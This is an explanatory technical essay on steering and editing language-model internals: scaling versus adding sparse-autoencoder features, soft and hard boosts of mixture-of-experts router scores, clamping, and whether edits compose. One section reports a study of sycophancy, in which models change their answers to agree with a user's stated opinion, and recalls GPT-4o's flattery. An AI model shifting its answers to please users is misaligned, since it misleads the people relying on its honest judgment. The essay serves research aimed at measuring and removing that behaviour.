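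Scaling a feature changes how strongly it acts but not how often, whereas adding a constant on every token also activates it where it was silent. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of tokens, with a mean value of 3 on those tokens. Doubling it raises its mean activation over all tokens from 0.06 to 0.12 and leaves its frequency at 2%. Adding 3 on every token raises the mean to 3.06, and 98% of that increase falls on tokens where the feature was silent. Adding a direction throughout a text therefore mostly forces recruitment, even if the aim was to strengthen something the model already does.

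Multiplying a feature's SAE activation has no effect when that activation is zero, but multiplying the vector's projection onto the feature's direction would amplify any faint signal below the SAE's threshold. The experiment that scaled the repetition subspace multiplied a projection.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) distinguishes between removing a feature by setting it to zero and removing it by setting it to its average value on the task. The second method weakly activates the feature on tokens where it was inactive.

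### How a small push becomes a switch

For an expert, the edit usually changes the router's score $s_i$ before the router selects experts and computes their gate weights. Bandarkar and colleagues compare a soft boost with a hard one:

$$\text{soft: } s_i' = s_i + \lambda\,\text{sd}(s), \qquad \text{hard: } s_i' = \max_j s_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $\text{sd}(s)$ is the standard deviation of the layer's scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny random number that breaks ties. To switch an expert off, researchers lower its score below all the others, as in the experiments on planning experts.

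A soft boost can produce either recruitment or reweighting. In the earlier four-expert example, the scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0 (standard deviation 0.71), and two experts were selected. The table shows an expert's gate weight when only that expert is boosted.

| Boosted expert | No boost | Soft, λ = 0.1 | Soft, λ = 0.5 | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (score 2.0) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
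| Expert 3 (score 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Expert 4 (score 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Expert 1 was already active, so the soft boost changes its weight smoothly. Expert 3 stays inactive until λ reaches about 0.14, when it displaces expert 2 and its weight jumps from 0 to 0.27. Expert 2 had the same weight just before the switch, because the two scores are equal at that point. The jump is therefore as large as the gate weight of the weakest selected expert, which is at most one eighth when the model selects eight experts per token. If it selects only one, the entire routed output changes at once.

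Hard boosts treat all the experts alike. Expert 4, which the router scored as a very poor match, gets the same weight as expert 3, and expert 1 gains nothing because it was already at the top. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that forcing an expert on is a stronger intervention than switching one off, since it fills one of only a few places. In their experiments, only boosts improved performance. Soft boosts worked better on math and hard boosts on medicine for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the reverse was true for GPT-OSS-20B.

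### Soft and hard boosts for problems shown as images

Some multimodal MoE models can read a math problem from an image and still solve it less reliably than the same problem in text. In *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B solved 92.8% of problems given as text and 87.4–89.0% of the same problems given as images. About 70% of the additional failures were reasoning errors rather than errors in reading the image. Xu and colleagues suspected that images lead the router to use too few of the experts suited to the problem.

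They identified those experts as the ones that ran at least 30 percentage points more often on text from the relevant field than on general text. Twenty examples were enough to find them. They then boosted these experts while the models worked on the image versions. As a control, they gave a soft boost to the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

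| | No boost | Random experts, soft | Chosen experts, hard | Chosen experts, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.7 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.2 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.9 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 49.1 |

The soft boost helped all three models, and the random control shows that the choice of experts mattered. The match between experts and task also mattered. On a geometry-heavy benchmark, experts chosen from matching problems raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 points, while experts chosen from elementary arithmetic raised it by 0.3 and lowered Llama 4's by 1.0.

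For Qwen, forcing the right experts on was about as harmful as gently boosting the wrong ones. The hard boost harmed Llama 4 most, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model selecting only one routed expert per token. Forcing an expert on therefore overrides the router's choice on every token. If a layer contains two forced experts, the random tie-breaker decides between them. The experiment had no control that forced random experts on, so the table can't show how much of the damage comes from forcing itself.

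The gains are also modest. On the image versions of the math problems, the soft boost raised Qwen's accuracy from 88.2% to 89.4%, closing about a quarter of the gap to text. A soft boost both recruits and reweights experts, so it isn't clear which produced the gains. Xu and colleagues could separate the two effects by using the boosted scores only to select experts and the original scores to weight them, then doing the reverse.

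### Multiplying scores instead

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, multiplied the scores of chosen experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. They studied two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. "Domain experts" are those the router selects often and confidently in a given field. "Driver experts" are those for which a small change in the routing scores changes the model's predictions a lot.

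On a test of recognizing emotions in dialogue, strengthening driver experts raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and weakening them lowered it by 8.3 to 11.0. For domain experts, the gains were 1.2 to 3.2 points and the losses 5.5 to 7.3. An expert's measured influence on predictions therefore predicted the effect of an edit better than how strongly the router favored it. However, the study has no random-expert control, so weakening almost any frequently used expert might cause some of these losses.

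The math results are harder to trust. Strengthening either kind of expert gave the same accuracy to four decimal places in each of the three models. The two sets don't seem to contain the same experts, because weakening them gave clearly different results, 81.3% and 75.8% in DeepSeek-MoE. One set of figures may be a copying error.

Multiplying a score is also a questionable way to strengthen an expert. Scores can be negative, and multiplying −1 by 1.2 gives −1.2, which makes selection less likely. Even with no negative scores, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. In the four-expert example, multiplying the third score by 1.2 raises it from 0.9 to 1.08, and the router selects that expert. Subtracting 1 from every original score gives 1, 0, −0.1 and −1, which leaves the router's original selection and weights unchanged. But multiplying the third score by 1.2 now lowers it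 to −0.12, and the expert remains unselected. Adding to the score avoids this problem.

### Steering toward an expert's position

The unusual model with thousands of very small experts allows a more direct kind of steering. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, the router places each token and each expert in a 64-dimensional space and selects the four nearest of 1,024 experts in a layer. To steer, the researchers move the token's position toward a chosen expert's position $c_{\text{target}}$:

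$$\text{pos}' = \text{normalize}(\text{pos} + \lambda\, c_{\text{target}})$$

With λ = 1, steering toward an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. The middle half of the changes ranged from 124% to 549%, and the probability fell for only one prompt. Some prompts, such as the beginning of a recipe, had nothing to do with time. For geographic words, the median increase was 56%. These increases are relative to the starting probability, so a 321% increase raises a probability of 1% to only 4.2%.

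The paper calls the effect dose-dependent but gives figures only for λ = 1. A full dose-response curve would help, because selecting only four experts should make the effect jump at certain strengths instead of growing smoothly.

Blocking an expert only has an effect if the router was selecting it. Blocking one temporal expert lowered the probability of temporal words by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered that of place names by 23%. Blocking an expert for number words did nothing, because the router hardly ever selected it on the test prompts. Steering toward number words still raised their probability by 63%, so recruiting an expert can work even when removing it does nothing.

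Steering toward two experts in the same layer worked badly. The temporal edit alone increased temporal words by 567%, and the geographic edit alone increased geographic words by 44%, but when combined the increases were 41% and 35%. Moving the token changes its distance to every expert in the layer, so each edit disturbs the other. Edits in different layers kept most of their separate effects. These models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and experts in larger models have much more varied functions.

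### Removing sycophancy from MoE models

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, test several edits on an unwanted behavior. They define sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stating an opinion, so agreeing with a user whose view the model already shared doesn't count. Each multiple-choice question has one version with the user's opinion and one without. If $\ell$ is the model's score for an answer option, the "belief push" is

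$$\Delta = \big(\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}}\big)_{\text{with opinion}} - \big(\ell_{\text{agree}} - \ell_{\text{disagree}}\big)_{\text{without}}$$

A push of zero means that the opinion makes no difference to the answer.

To find where the push arises, Hassani and colleagues swapped each component's activations between the two versions. They selected components for which inserting the activation from the opinion-free version reduced the push and inserting the activation from the other version produced it. These components lie in the later half of each model.

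| | Attention blocks | Attention heads | MoE blocks | Routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Granite | 6 | 13 | 3 | 6 |

Of the three models, only Qwen has shared experts, which process every token. Because they always run, a search for experts that the router uses differently when the user states an opinion can't find them. Hassani and colleagues take this as the reason the search found no experts in Qwen, and conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run. That fits the results, but Qwen also has routed experts that the search could have found. Swapping only the shared experts' outputs would test whether they push the model toward agreeing with the user.

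Attention heads and shared experts always run, so any change in them counts as reweighting at that level.

The researchers then compared three ways of subtracting the belief direction $d$, the average difference between a component's activations with and without the opinion. With $o$ as the component's output and $\hat d$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the edits are

$$\text{fixed: } o - c\,d \qquad \text{proportional: } o - c\,(o\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d \qquad \text{gated: } o - (1-m)\,c\,d$$

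Fixed subtraction removes the same amount every time. Proportional subtraction multiplies whatever lies along the direction by $1-c$. The learned gate computes $m$, a number between 0 and 1, from the component's current activation, so it can subtract a lot in one context and almost nothing in another. Training adjusts only the gate, rewarding a smaller belief push, unchanged answers when there is no opinion, correct factual answers, and general behavior close to the original.

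Suppose a component's output extends 5 units along the belief direction when the user gives an opinion and 4 units when they don't.

| Edit | With opinion | Without opinion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Fixed subtraction of 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Proportional, $c$ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate that opens only for opinions | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Fixed subtraction does not change the difference between activations with and without an opinion, so it could not reduce the belief push if the rest of the model were linear. Any reduction it achieves depends on nonlinear effects later in the model. Proportional subtraction removes the difference, but it also removes the activation that is present without an opinion. An ideal gate would remove only the activation that the opinion adds.

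The actual results are averages over three random seeds. Each cell lists results for OLMoE, Qwen and Granite, in that order. The last three columns show the score after the edit as a percentage of the original, for school math (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| | Push removed (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 42 / 31 / 38 | 72 / 65 / 75 | 92 / 93 / 99 | 101 / 98 / 93 |
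| Proportional | 77 / 87 / 60 | 100 / 92 / 103 | 86 / 85 / 80 | 102 / 86 / 66 |
| Learned gate | 90 / 63 / 32 | 115 / 111 / 115 | 82 / 85 / 89 | 98 / 96 / 96 |

The two edits that adapt to the activation generally removed much more of the push and preserved math far better. But they lowered MMLU scores more than fixed subtraction did, and the gate's loss of 11–18% is large. Proportional subtraction also cut Granite's TruthfulQA score by a third, perhaps because it deletes signal that the model needs when no opinion is present. The gate avoided most of that loss but removed only 32% of Granite's push. Hassani and colleagues sensibly don't interpret the math scores above 100 as better reasoning.

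Two simpler methods did poorly. Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 8–29%. Steering the router away from experts associated with the opinion removed 23–41% of the push but cut math scores to 68–85% of the original. Comparing this routing edit with the subtractions isn't quite fair, because the subtractions acted only on the token where the model gives its answer. The routing edit evidently affected ordinary text too, since it made OLMoE and Granite noticeably worse at predicting it.

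That narrow scope also limits what we can conclude about safety from the results. The tests cover one answer token in multiple-choice questions, and the check on ordinary text can't reveal damage because the edit never acts on that text. The flattery in GPT-4o appeared throughout whole replies, and nobody has tested whether a gate like this would suppress it without making the text worse.

The same study also compares subtracting with multiplying under otherwise equal conditions, which is rare. Before choosing the final gate, Hassani and colleagues tried one that multiplies the component's whole output by $m$. It removed 27% of the push in OLMoE, 79% in Qwen and 55% in Granite, while the subtracting gate removed 99%, about 66% and 32%, respectively. Subtracting therefore removed more in OLMoE, and multiplying removed more in Qwen and Granite. When training began from the components already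 linked to sycophancy, the multiplying gate removed 84% in OLMoE but lowered math scores across the three models by an average of 18%.

### Clamping SAE features

Clamping is common in work on SAE features, but it mixes recruitment with reweighting. Clamping a feature to 3 turns it on where it was inactive and weakens it where it was at 5. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition instead because a clamp can push in opposite directions on different tokens.

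Interventions can also require extreme values. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers usually had to clamp a feature outside the range observed in the SAE's training data to get an interesting effect. They typically tried values up to ten times the observed maximum, in either direction. They suspect this was necessary because related features normally activate together, and they changed only one. If so, a large effect from a clamp is weak evidence of what the feature does at its normal strength.

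*AxBench* (2025) compared clamping directly with addition and found that clamping steered models less well on average, though it worked much better in a 9-billion-parameter model than in a 2-billion-parameter one. No comparable study has tested clamping against multiplying, the comparison that matters most for a feature that has only become stronger.

Stronger edits can also do disproportionate harm. *ScopeSAE* (2026) doubled the strength of its interventions and measured the damage to text prediction. The damage rose 4.3-fold with features from a TopK SAE but only 1.6-fold with the paper's own SAE design, so a strength that is safe for one SAE may be unsafe for another.

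Duan found that how often and how strongly a feature fires poorly predict the side effects of steering with it. Duan added 300 features in each of four models and recorded whether each feature's effect was consistent across contexts and how many other features it disturbed. Other statistics, such as how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features, were better predictors in all four models, but the best one differed from model to model.

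The choice of feature can matter more than the choice of operation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that respond to a concept in the text from features that make the model write about it. Steering works much better with the second group. A feature that is reliable for monitoring may therefore be a poor choice for editing.

### Do the effects of several features add up?

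Behavior usually depends on several features, so developers would like to predict the effect of editing several features together from the effects of editing each one alone. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on a prompt, removed many subsets of them and measured the effect on a behavior, such as choosing the right verb form. They then checked how much of the variation the sum of the individual effects failed to explain.

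For six behaviors in each of three models, adding up the separate effects of removing active features typically left 2–8% of the combined effect unexplained. The effects are therefore nearly additive, at least in the later layers where they were measured. Halving the size of each removal usually made the sum more accurate.

Adding directions gave a very different result. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions, each in its own layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

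The removal and recruitment tests differed in what they measured as well as in the kind of edit, so they don't establish that removal is predictable and recruitment isn't. The removal test used a smoothly varying score on a single prompt, while the recruitment test used accuracy, which changes only when another answer becomes the model's top choice. Two directions might each move the model halfway to a different answer, so that neither changes the accuracy alone but both together do. The effects on accuracy would then not add up, even if the effects on the scores did. Running both kinds of edit on the same prompts, with the same smooth score, would show how much of the difference in predictability comes from the edits themselves.

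### Matching the edit to the change

If a component activates on the same tokens as before but more strongly, the natural correction is to scale its activation down. For a feature whose typical value has risen from 3 to 4, multiplying by 0.75 restores the original value and leaves the feature at zero on tokens where it is inactive. Subtracting 1 everywhere would restore the same average on active tokens, but it would also set the feature to −1 on inactive tokens, a value it never takes on its own.

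A component that has started to act in the wrong context should be removed only in that context. For example, removing the fictional-villain feature everywhere would repair the medical answers in which it began to fire, but would also weaken the villains in stories. A gate that responds to context could suppress the feature only in medical answers, though the losses on MMLU show that current gates are far from precise.

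Multiplying the output of an inactive component has no effect because that output is zero. To activate a useful component, developers have to add the feature's direction or raise the expert's router score. For experts, a soft boost is safer to try first because the router can still exclude a poorly matched expert, although a hard boost sometimes works better. If training has rotated the component's direction, researchers should find the new direction before making any of these edits.

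These matches follow mostly from the arithmetic. None of the experiments first established whether a behavior came from recruitment or reweighting and then compared edits for each case. A direct test would use two fine-tuned models, one in which a feature fires in new contexts and one in which it fires more strongly in the old ones. Researchers would apply multiplication, addition and a learned gate to both models, adjust each edit until it reduced the unwanted behavior by the same amount, and compare how much each edit harmed the model's other behavior, including long written answers.
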